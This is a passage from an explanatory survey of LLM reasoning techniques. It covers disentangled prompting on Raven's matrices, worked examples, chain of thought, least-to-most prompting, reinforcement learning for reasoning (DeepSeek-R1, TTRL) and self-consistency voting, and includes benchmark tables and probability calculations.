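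The results by rule on I-RAVEN look similar, since the entangled prompt reduced accuracy most on arithmetic. But the mechanism can't be quite the same, because the prompt told GPT-4 to return only the missing numbers, which left little written reasoning to cut short. The models given separate questions lost accuracy even though nothing suggested that the questions were connected. Some of the gain from disentangled prompting on I-RAVEN could therefore come from giving the model less to do at once, even if it already treats the attributes as independent.

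Separate queries can also help when the parts depend on each other. *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) tested this on two linked steps: completing a chain of reasoning and then reasoning towards the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, using two queries instead of one raised the share of exactly correct answers from 58.7% to 64.2% for Google's small Gemma2-9B. For OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, the share rose only from 70.2% to 71.1%, and a more lenient score fell slightly. The small gain for o3 suggests that stronger models need less of this help, although Li and colleagues' results show that they still need some.

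*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) made much the same comparison with 115 children aged 6 to 10. The children solved small matrix puzzles with three features, drawing the missing panel instead of choosing it from a list. They got 56% of the features right when all three were in one matrix and 89% when each had its own matrix. Doing the separated puzzles first didn't improve their results on the combined ones. The researchers think this may be because the instructions for both versions already told the children to work on one part at a time. If so, the children knew the method but still found it hard to carry out without help from the layout. Although the study tested children rather than language models, it shows how splitting a problem can help someone who already knows that its parts are separate.

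This research also suggests that splitting a puzzle in advance changes what it measures. *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the critical function in such tests is dividing a complex whole into simple parts and attending to them one by one. Duncan and colleagues designed matrix problems that are trivial once divided. Adults with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, still did poorly on these, but did much better when the layout separated the parts. If Duncan and colleagues are right, disentangled prompting removes much of what makes Raven's matrices a test of intelligence in people. GPT-4's 91.4% would then mostly measure how well it finds a rule in a single sequence of numbers, and comparing it with the scores of people who had to divide the puzzle themselves would overstate the model's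 ability.

### Answers from the last row

Finding the rule in a Raven's matrix is supposed to require the two finished rows, but GPT-3 beat chance without them on RAVEN puzzles with a single figure in each panel. Hu and colleagues found that it did even better on puzzles with a three-by-three grid of figures in each panel, scoring 73.0% from the unfinished last row alone. It scored 12.4%, no better than chance, on puzzles with one figure above another. Models also beat chance from the last row on I-RAVEN, so RAVEN's flawed wrong answers can't fully explain these results.

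Splitting the prompts by attribute raised these last-row scores further. There were no finished rows to learn from, so the split can't have helped the models infer rules across rows. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encodes some prior knowledge about the task. Perhaps 6 is a more obvious continuation of "6, 6" when the numbers stand alone than when they are inside brackets. This may also explain some of the gain with complete puzzles, but it can't explain the arithmetic results, where the natural continuation of a row is usually wrong.

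Many of the remaining errors in the 2024 study look like such continuations. Hersche and colleagues checked whether each wrong answer matched a rule that a solver might have inferred from the end of the matrix. After "8, 7", for example, the model might repeat the 7 or count down to 6. Such rules could explain 32 of GPT-4's 68 errors and 57 of Llama-3's 142. The match is only suggestive, because a wrong answer could easily fit one of the rules by accident. That rule accepts any of the three values in the second row whenever the third row begins with values from that row.

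Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in the same version of GPT-4. When they moved the empty position in Webb and colleagues' digit matrices away from the bottom-right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 probably understood the changed format, because it correctly identified the position of the gap nine times out of nine in a separate check with a simple puzzle. It seems to have relied partly on the answer being the next thing to write. Every prompt in the I-RAVEN experiments, entangled or disentangled, has the gap in the bottom-right corner.

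### A puzzle that the split cannot solve

The assumption behind disentangled prompting holds for every puzzle in I-RAVEN, so the benchmark can't show what happens when the assumption fails. It fails in the following invented puzzle.

| Attribute | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3, 6, 4 | 4, 3, 6 | 6, 4, ? |
| Size | 5, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 5, ? |
| Colour | 8, 7, 6 | 5, 5, 11 | 8, 9, ? |

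Shape and size both follow the distribute-three rule, so the missing values are 3 and 1. Colour is the sum of shape and size in all eight given panels. For example, the first panel has shape 3, size 5 and colour 8, and the next has 6, 1 and 7. The missing colour is therefore 3 + 1 = 4.

A model given only the colours cannot work this out. The top row falls by 1 at each step, but the middle row doesn't. Neither addition nor subtraction gives the third number in the complete rows, and the two rows contain different values, which rules out distribute three. The model would probably answer 10, because the last row begins 8, 9. Asking again would not help, since the prompt lacks the necessary information. The program that matches the answers to the candidates might still pick the right panel by shape and size, but only if no other candidate shared both.

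An entangled prompt contains everything needed to find the answer if the numbers are in a suitable form. In the notation of the 2024 study, the first panel would read (3, 0.5, 80). The sum would be hard to spot because, in the printed numbers, colour equals 10 times the shape plus 100 times the size. The scaling that helps a model keep the attributes apart also makes a connection between them harder to notice. Even the study's entangled prompts therefore somewhat favour independent attributes, though they don't remove the evidence of a connection.

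A compromise would be to ask for each attribute separately but show the whole matrix every time. The combined answer would then have the probability

$$P(s \mid M)\; P(d \mid M)\; P(c \mid M)$$

This could solve the invented puzzle, because the colour depends on the whole matrix. It would still use three queries. Each prompt would again contain all the numbers, so the model would lose some of the benefit of having less to process in each query.

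The compromise still treats the three answers as independent. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) analyses this assumption in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. Many such systems predict each fact about an image separately and multiply the probabilities. For $n$ yes-or-no facts, the network then produces only $n$ probabilities instead of one for each of the $2^n$ possible combinations.

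Separate predictions cannot express some states of uncertainty. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that is either red or green, with equal probability, but never both. Separate predictions would give red and green a probability of one half each. Multiplying these gives a probability of one quarter that both lights are on, which the rules forbid. A model can avoid this only by setting one of the probabilities to zero, which means being certain that one of the lights is off without any evidence.

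Researchers disagree about how much harm this does in practice. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that common training methods push such systems towards overconfident predictions. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue that the tendency to favour one valid solution comes from improper use of the methods, not from independence itself. The dispute is about training, which prompting doesn't involve, but the traffic light calculation applies to any set of separate answers.

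On I-RAVEN this limit hardly matters, because each puzzle has one intended answer and a solver that finds the rules is certain of it. It would matter for a puzzle with two equally good solutions, such as shape 3 with colour 1 or shape 6 with colour 7. If a model answered the shape and colour prompts separately, choosing at random each time, half of its combined answers would pair the shape from one solution with the colour from the other.

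## Worked examples, reasoning steps and what models now learn in training

When a prompt splits a puzzle by attribute, the model still has to work out which rules are possible. Including solved puzzles in the prompt can help with this, but when Hersche and colleagues added 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 85.4%.

### Solved puzzles in the prompt

*In-context examples* are solved problems placed before the question in a prompt. The model then continues a text that already contains several problems of the same kind with their answers. Every I-RAVEN prompt does this to a small degree, because the two finished rows are examples of the rule. Hersche and colleagues added complete matrices, drawn at random from I-RAVEN's training set, and replaced any example whose given panels matched those in the question.

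Whoever adds such examples supplies the format of an answer and the family of rules. The examples never name a rule, but they show which ones occur. If a prompt about colours has 16 random examples and the four rules are equally common, the chance that at least one example uses arithmetic is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{16} \approx 99\%$$

On average, four of the 16 would. A model that had not considered addition and subtraction would therefore have several chances to notice them.

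| Disentangled, predictive prompts | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, one answer | 91.4% | 83.2% |
| 16 examples, one answer | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| No examples, vote over seven answers | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| 16 examples, vote over seven answers | 86.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4 solved 30 fewer puzzles with the examples, a drop of about three standard errors, and 34 fewer with voting over seven answers. Llama-3 solved eight more with the examples, a gain of less than one standard error, and one more with voting. The examples clearly hurt GPT-4's performance, but it is uncertain whether they helped Llama-3's at all.

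Hersche and colleagues note that GPT-4 could not make use of the examples, but they don't explain why. They also don't report accuracy by rule for these runs, so the puzzles GPT-4 lost could be of any kind. One possible cause is that about 12 of the 16 examples follow a different rule from the question, which gives the model many wrong patterns to imitate. The examples may also have had little to add, since GPT-4 already handled the format and got nearly everything except arithmetic right.

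### Writing out the steps

The I-RAVEN examples go straight from the problem to the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the reasoning steps in between. One of their examples is about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In an ordinary prompt, the example gives only the answer, 11. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model then answers 27. In a chain-of-thought prompt, the example also explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

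The text between the question and the answer is called the *chain of thought*. The prompt writer sets the order of work, so that the model calculates the intermediate amounts before giving the answer. This also gives the model room for serial computation, in which each calculation depends on the result of the previous one.

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a model with 80 layers answers immediately, it must compute the answer within those 80 layers. If it writes 50 tokens first, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the answer can depend on up to 51 × 80 = 4,080 layers of sequential computation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also describes written steps as extending computation beyond the model's layers.

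Extra tokens alone are not enough. In one control, Wei and colleagues had the models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed for the problem. Writing dots worked about as well as the ordinary prompt, and so did putting the reasoning after the answer. The steps apparently have to contain something the model can use, such as the 6 balls in the two cans. But the models had presumably never learned to calculate while writing dots, so the control does not rule out that some other model could.

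Chain-of-thought prompting with eight handwritten examples raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a 2022 Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and often wrote fluent but illogical steps. The gains were tiny or negative on problems that needed only one step. The exact wording of the examples mattered less, since three people wrote separate sets of reasoning for the same problems and all three sets beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

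Models could achieve much of the gain without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question and compared this with worked examples on GSM8K, using a version of GPT-3.

| What the prompt contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without steps | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
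| Eight examples with steps | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, each beginning with the phrase | 51.5% |

The phrase contains no information about arithmetic or this set of problems, yet it accounts for 30 of the 38 points gained by using examples with steps. So the examples helped mostly by getting the model to write out steps before it answered, which it must have learned how to do from its training text. The other 8 points are a better estimate of what the content of the examples contributed, but a rough one, because Kojima and colleagues ran each set of examples only once.

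Some apparent gains came from the way Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, adding "Let's think step by step" seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. When they ended the prompt with "The answer is" instead of wording adapted to the question type, accuracy was 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. Without the phrase, the prompt with adapted wording had probably failed to produce answers the scoring program could read.

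### Lists of subproblems

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model works out the steps as it solves the problem. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a separate stage for dividing the problem. The model is first shown examples of problems divided into easier ones, and it divides the new problem in the same way. It then solves the parts in order, one query at a time, and each prompt includes the answers so far.

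One task used to test least-to-most prompting was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The examples in the prompt found the answer for a longer list by adding one letter to the answer for the list without its last word. With this approach, a GPT-3 model got 74.0% of 12-word lists right, compared with 31.8% when it was given chain-of-thought examples that worked through every list from the beginning. Using eight chain-of-thought examples instead of two raised the score only to 38.4%, so little of the difference can come from the additional text in the least-to-most prompt.

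The gain was larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a series of actions, here one jump and three looks. Accuracy on commands with long action sequences rose from 16.2% with chain of thought to 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Both methods used the same 14 translation examples, which Zhou and colleagues had chosen to cover the full meaning of the commands. Least-to-most prompting added eight examples of how to divide a command. The researchers also had the model write repeated actions in a compact notation, which a short program then expanded. The prompts contained most of a grammar for SCAN, though the model still had to apply it to new commands.

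On GSM8K, where no simple recipe divides every problem, the gain over chain of thought was small, from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that needed at least five steps, but fell from 76.7% to 74.5% on those that needed two. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had missed if a person divided them up by hand, and they note that someone who knows how to break a problem into simpler ones has, in effect, already solved it. They also report that prompts for dividing problems transfer poorly, so examples of dividing word problems don't teach a model to divide a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

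Disentangled prompting is also a form of decomposition, but the list of subproblems is always the same and comes from the researchers' code. Its three questions are independent, while the parts in least-to-most prompting build on each other. So three separate prompts can't solve the invented puzzle in which colour is the sum of shape and size. A least-to-most version could ask for the shape and size first, then ask for the colour, giving the model both answers and the full matrix. The prompt writer would still have to know that colour comes last, or rely on the model to work that out.

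### Where written steps help

By 2024, chain of thought was a common default for any task that seemed to need reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT*, checked whether the evidence supported this practice. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as sorting words or following an algorithm, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Across all other kinds of task, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

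Sprague and colleagues found much the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. This check was useful because published comparisons might favour a technique that researchers hope will work. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output.

They then separated planning (turning a problem into equations or formal statements) from execution (working these out). Chain of thought mostly helped with execution, but models did better still when they wrote only the plan and passed it to an ordinary solver program. Written steps therefore help most with work that conventional software already does more reliably.

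Written steps therefore seem likely to help with the arithmetic rule in Raven's matrices. But Hersche and colleagues left chain of thought out of their comparison of techniques, so GPT-4 scored 73.6% on arithmetic while writing out almost no steps.

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports an earlier test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model on text versions of RAVEN puzzles. When the models chose answers from a list, chain of thought lowered the accuracy of all three. When they wrote the answers themselves, it improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, while the other two stayed level or did slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the models understood the task but could not reason about it faithfully. This conclusion applies to models from 2023, whose makers had not yet trained them to reason at length.

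### Steps learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without showing it how to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way.

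For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. Each solution earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format, but none for the quality of the reasoning. Training then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and four are correct. The correctness rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the correct solutions more likely, including any habits of working that helped produce them. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

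R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions also became much longer, and it began to check its results, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches without being shown examples. R1-Zero learned to write out steps because doing so led to rewards, so it doesn't need to be asked for them as models did in 2022.

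Some of the structure still came from people. The training template contained an instruction to think first and answer afterwards, and the format reward favoured solutions that put the reasoning between tags. Guo and colleagues write that they limited themselves to this format, "avoiding any content-specific biases". In Mitchell's sense of the word, the template is a bias, though a weak one that leaves the content of the steps open. The model had also already learned from text that contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

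R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the released model, R1, with thousands of examples of reasoning in a more human style, which made its reasoning more readable. Much of R1's accuracy came from reinforcement learning. An early version trained on the examples scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, a round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and the final R1 scored 79.8%.

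### The most frequent answer as a training label

DeepSeek's method needs problems with known answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces those answers with the majority vote among the model's own answers. Self-consistency uses the vote as part of the scaffold and leaves the model unchanged, while TTRL uses it to determine which answers the model learns to repeat.

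For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program takes the most frequent answer as the label. Training then uses 32 of the solutions, giving a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

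The model trained on the test questions, although without their answers, so these are not ordinary test scores. It also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. More surprisingly, models scored higher with a single answer after training than they had with a vote before it, in one case by more than 20 points. As the model improves, its votes become more accurate, and so do the labels for the next round of training.

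It's less clear why the method works when most of the votes are wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that the most frequent answer is wrong and makes up a share $w$ of the solutions, while the correct answer makes up a smaller share $c$. The program wrongly rewards the first group and wrongly gives the second group nothing. All the other solutions are wrong and rightly get nothing, so the share of correct rewards is

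$$1 - w - c$$

If the wrong answers are widely scattered, $w$ is small and most rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit". At the start, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's answers on average.

This explanation is incomplete, because the errors are not spread evenly. When the label is wrong, training rewards only wrong solutions, so rewards that are 80% accurate overall may still push the model towards a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote with each round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the voting reward as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement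 Learning* (2026), the correct answer is not always the most frequent one, especially on complex tasks, where a majority can reflect a systematic error.

Researchers have proposed fixes such as checking answers with an outside tool or monitoring how often a problem's label changes. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps the voting rule unchanged and selects which questions the model trains on.

Part of TTRL's gain may have little to do with reasoning. Zuo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy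 was 71.2%. The model may often have been able to solve these problems but failed to give a readable answer before reaching the limit. If so, training on the vote partly showed it what form an answer takes, much as an in-context example would.

### Whether asking for steps still helps

If a model has learned to write out its reasoning, an instruction to do so should add little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. Mathstral was trained specifically for mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong results in mathematics, and Llama-3.1 is a general model without a focus on mathematics. For the prompts with examples, the researchers chose between one and 16 examples at random and averaged the results over ten runs. The scores given below for these prompts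 are each model's best across all numbers of examples and both methods of reading the answers.

| What the prompt contains | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples with the dataset's own solutions | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples with the model's own solutions | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |

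The phrase that added 30 points to GPT-3 in 2022 added 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, but 14.1 for Llama-3.1. In one example the researchers print, Llama-3.1 gave a wrong answer first and then wrote reasoning to support it, even after reaching the correct number partway through. Prompting a model to reason before answering is still useful if the model tends to answer first.

Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that the examples distract a capable model, which has to imitate someone else's style and format while it solves the problem. Using Mathstral's own solutions as examples almost removed the loss, which supports this explanation. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5. The paper's text gives its best score with dataset examples as 83.4%, a loss of about 5 points, but the full results include the 87.6% mentioned above,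 a loss of only 1 point. The scoring method also made a large difference. With one example and no instruction about format, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state just the final number.

An unfamiliar style can't fully explain why worked examples can lower the accuracy of models that reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models solved problems similar to each question, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for all five, even though some had been trained on R1's reasoning and its style was therefore familiar. On the 2025 AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8%.

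Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Models copy steps from an example that only resembles the question, and they fail to adapt a useful method. In one case of failed adaptation, the example was about choosing chairs so that no two were next to each other. The question instead ruled out choosing three in a row, but the model applied the rule about pairs. Their illustration of copying is less convincing. The model concluded from an example that two sets of digits in a number divisible by 22 must each add up to 18. The researchers count this as an error, but the conclusion is correct if the number uses each of the digits from 1 to 8 once.

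Examples can still help such models in a different form. Wang and colleagues had the model compare the example with the question, write down which methods might carry over, and then solve the question without the example in view. This raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, from 34% to 48%. o1-mini, an earlier OpenAI model trained to reason at length, gained only 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

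Developers' advice has changed accordingly. Guo and colleagues recommend describing the problem to R1 directly and specifying the output format, without examples, because examples consistently worsened its performance. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's guide to its o-series reasoning models advises against chain-of-thought prompts. Ku's law school test fits this advice, since detailed guidance on method made almost no difference to GPT-5's performance.

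### Learned structure and supplied structure

A practical way to test whether a model has learned a piece of structure is to remove it from the prompt. Without the instruction to think step by step, Mathstral loses 2.3 points on GSM8K and Llama-3.1 loses 14.1, so Mathstral has learned more of that structure. The test is less useful for judging how general the learning is, because a model trained on a benchmark's own questions, as in TTRL, may no longer need a hint on that benchmark but still need it elsewhere.

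Some structure depends on the task at hand, so a model can't learn it in training. A model may have learned to check its work, but only the prompt or the examples can make clear that a program expects three bare numbers. This is consistent with DeepSeek's advice to leave out worked examples but still specify the output format.

Hersche and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study. They had access only to a preview of OpenAI's o1, and they cite another group's tests in which an early version of the model scored 18% on RAVEN. A model that reasons at length could, in principle, do much of what their scaffold did for GPT-4. Given an entangled prompt, it could list the shapes, sizes and colours separately, test each rule on the finished rows and check its arithmetic before answering. The model would then be separating the attributes itself, though it would not be choosing them.

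## Self-consistency: sampling several answers and taking the most frequent

In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, and a program returns the most frequent answer. Unlike splitting a puzzle, adding examples or asking for steps, this doesn't change the prompt. With seven answers per prompt instead of one, GPT-4's accuracy on I-RAVEN rose from 91.4% to 93.2%, its best score in the 2024 study.

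### The algorithm and its first results

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the method as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting. It has three steps:

1. Sample $m$ outputs for the same prompt, each with its own reasoning path.
2. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each output, for example the number after "The answer is".
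3. Return the answer with the most votes:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i = a\right]$$

In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM 540B answered 40 when it always picked the most likely next token, because it subtracted only the first 20 miles. Two sampled reasoning paths reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Self-consistency counts only the final answers, so both paths are votes for 25.

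Self-consistency depends on three assumptions. The program must detect when two answers are the same, which is easy for the whole numbers in a matrix but harder for algebraic expressions. Correct reasoning paths must reach the same answer, so a puzzle with two equally good solutions could split the vote. Wrong answers must vary enough that none gets more votes than the right one. These assumptions aren't specific to a subject, so self-consistency supplies much less knowledge about a puzzle than splitting it by attribute does. It is still a bias in Mitchell's sense, because it favours one answer over others for reasons that don't come from the puzzle.

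Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question and compared the most frequent answer with a single answer generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. These are their results on the GSM8K word problems, for models that are now several generations old.

| Model | One answer | Vote over 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
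| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Sampling different reasoning paths helped more than varying the prompt. With LaMDA, a vote over 40 orderings of the same worked examples reached only 19.2% accuracy.

Giving more weight to outputs to which the model assigned higher probabilities did not help. With probabilities normalised for length, PaLM's weighted vote scored 74.1%, essentially the same as the plain count. Wang and colleagues found that the normalised probabilities were very close together, so the weights barely affected the result. Without normalisation, the score fell to 59.9%, probably because every additional token lowers an output's raw probability, so longer solutions count for less.

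Later work supports the plain count over votes weighted by signs of the model's own confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven such weightings with eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Weights from outside the model can help. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, weighted votes by scores from a reward model, a separate model that rates solutions, and this consistently did better than plain voting.

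### How a vote changes accuracy

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. With seven samples, the vote is correct if at least four are:

$$P(\text{vote correct}) = \sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k} p^k (1-p)^{7-k}$$

This comes to about 0.71 if $p$ is 0.6 and about 0.29 if $p$ is 0.4. Voting makes the more common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct, and more samples strengthen this effect.

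| Chance that one sample is correct | Seven votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.997 | almost 1 |

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If seven samples give 12, 12, 12, 7, 9, 15 and 4, the program returns 12, although four of the samples gave other answers.

Suppose that the correct answer again has a probability of 0.4, but that six different wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, and that the program breaks ties at random. The correct answer gets at least four of the seven votes 29% of the time, which guarantees that it wins. It gets exactly three votes another 29% of the time and then wins about 95% of the time, because the other four votes are spread over six wrong answers. It gets only two votes 26% of the time and still wins about 40% of the time. Altogether,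 the vote is correct about 67% of the time, compared with 29% when all the errors fall on one wrong answer. Each sample is equally likely to be correct in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the errors are spread.

Hersche and colleagues used an odd number of samples to help prevent ties. This always works when there are two possible answers, but a missing value in a matrix can have more than two, so seven samples can still tie by splitting three, three and one.

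### The modal ceiling

A model's *modal answer* to a question is the one it gives most often under repeated sampling. As the number of samples grows, the frequencies in the sample approach the model's own probabilities, so the winner of the vote becomes the modal answer. Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the accuracy of voting therefore converges to a fixed limit, and that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the same limit and call it the *modal ceiling*:

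$$\pi_{\text{mode}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_q^{*} = c_q\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, $a_q^{*}$ is the modal answer to problem $q$, and $c_q$ is the correct answer. The formula gives the share of problems whose modal answer is correct. It doesn't depend on the number of samples, so drawing more samples can't raise the ceiling.

On the other problems, more samples make the vote worse. If the correct answer has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ samples is

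$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

*Coverage* is the share of problems in a benchmark for which at least one sampled answer is correct. If there are only two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability $p = 0.4$, the correct answer appears among seven samples 97% of the time but wins the vote only 29% of the time. With 101 samples, it is almost certain to appear but wins only 2% of the time. Each additional sample would therefore help a program that could recognise the correct answer, but not one that only counts votes.

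Bay and Yearick measured this gap in sampling records that other researchers had released for three models from Meta.

| Model and problems | Samples per problem | Single answer | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3 70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, the vote barely improved after about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising. The small model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most frequent one on 45%. More than half of the successful votes therefore came from problems where the model was usually wrong but its errors were spread across different answers, as in the example with six wrong answers.

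High coverage does not always mean that a model can solve a problem. Seven independent random guesses among I-RAVEN's eight answer panels would include the right one in 61% of puzzles. If a model attempts a word problem 10,000 times and the answer is a small whole number, a few correct answers may also come from faulty reasoning. The gap between coverage and voting accuracy is an upper limit on what better selection could recover, and some of that gap may be due to luck.

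The vote in these records levels off but doesn't fall. A fall is possible when a benchmark contains both easy and hard questions, as Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, showed. Suppose that a model answers 60% of the questions correctly with probability 0.9 and the other 40% with probability 0.4, and that each question has two possible answers. Its overall accuracy would be:

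| Votes per question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 71.4% | about 61% |

A few votes are enough to get nearly all the easy questions right, but accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling as votes are added. Overall accuracy peaks at three votes and eventually drops below that of a single answer. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions.

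An average can also hide losses on individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond. For Qwen2.5 7B, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3 8B, it lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions but raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%.

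These figures are compatible because many small losses can coexist with a few large gains. Voting can lower a model's accuracy by at most 10 points on a question it answers correctly 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points on one it answers correctly 40% of the time, if its errors are spread across different wrong answers. Both models also scored close to the 25% expected from blind guessing on four-option questions, so GPQA-Diamond was an unfavourable test for them.

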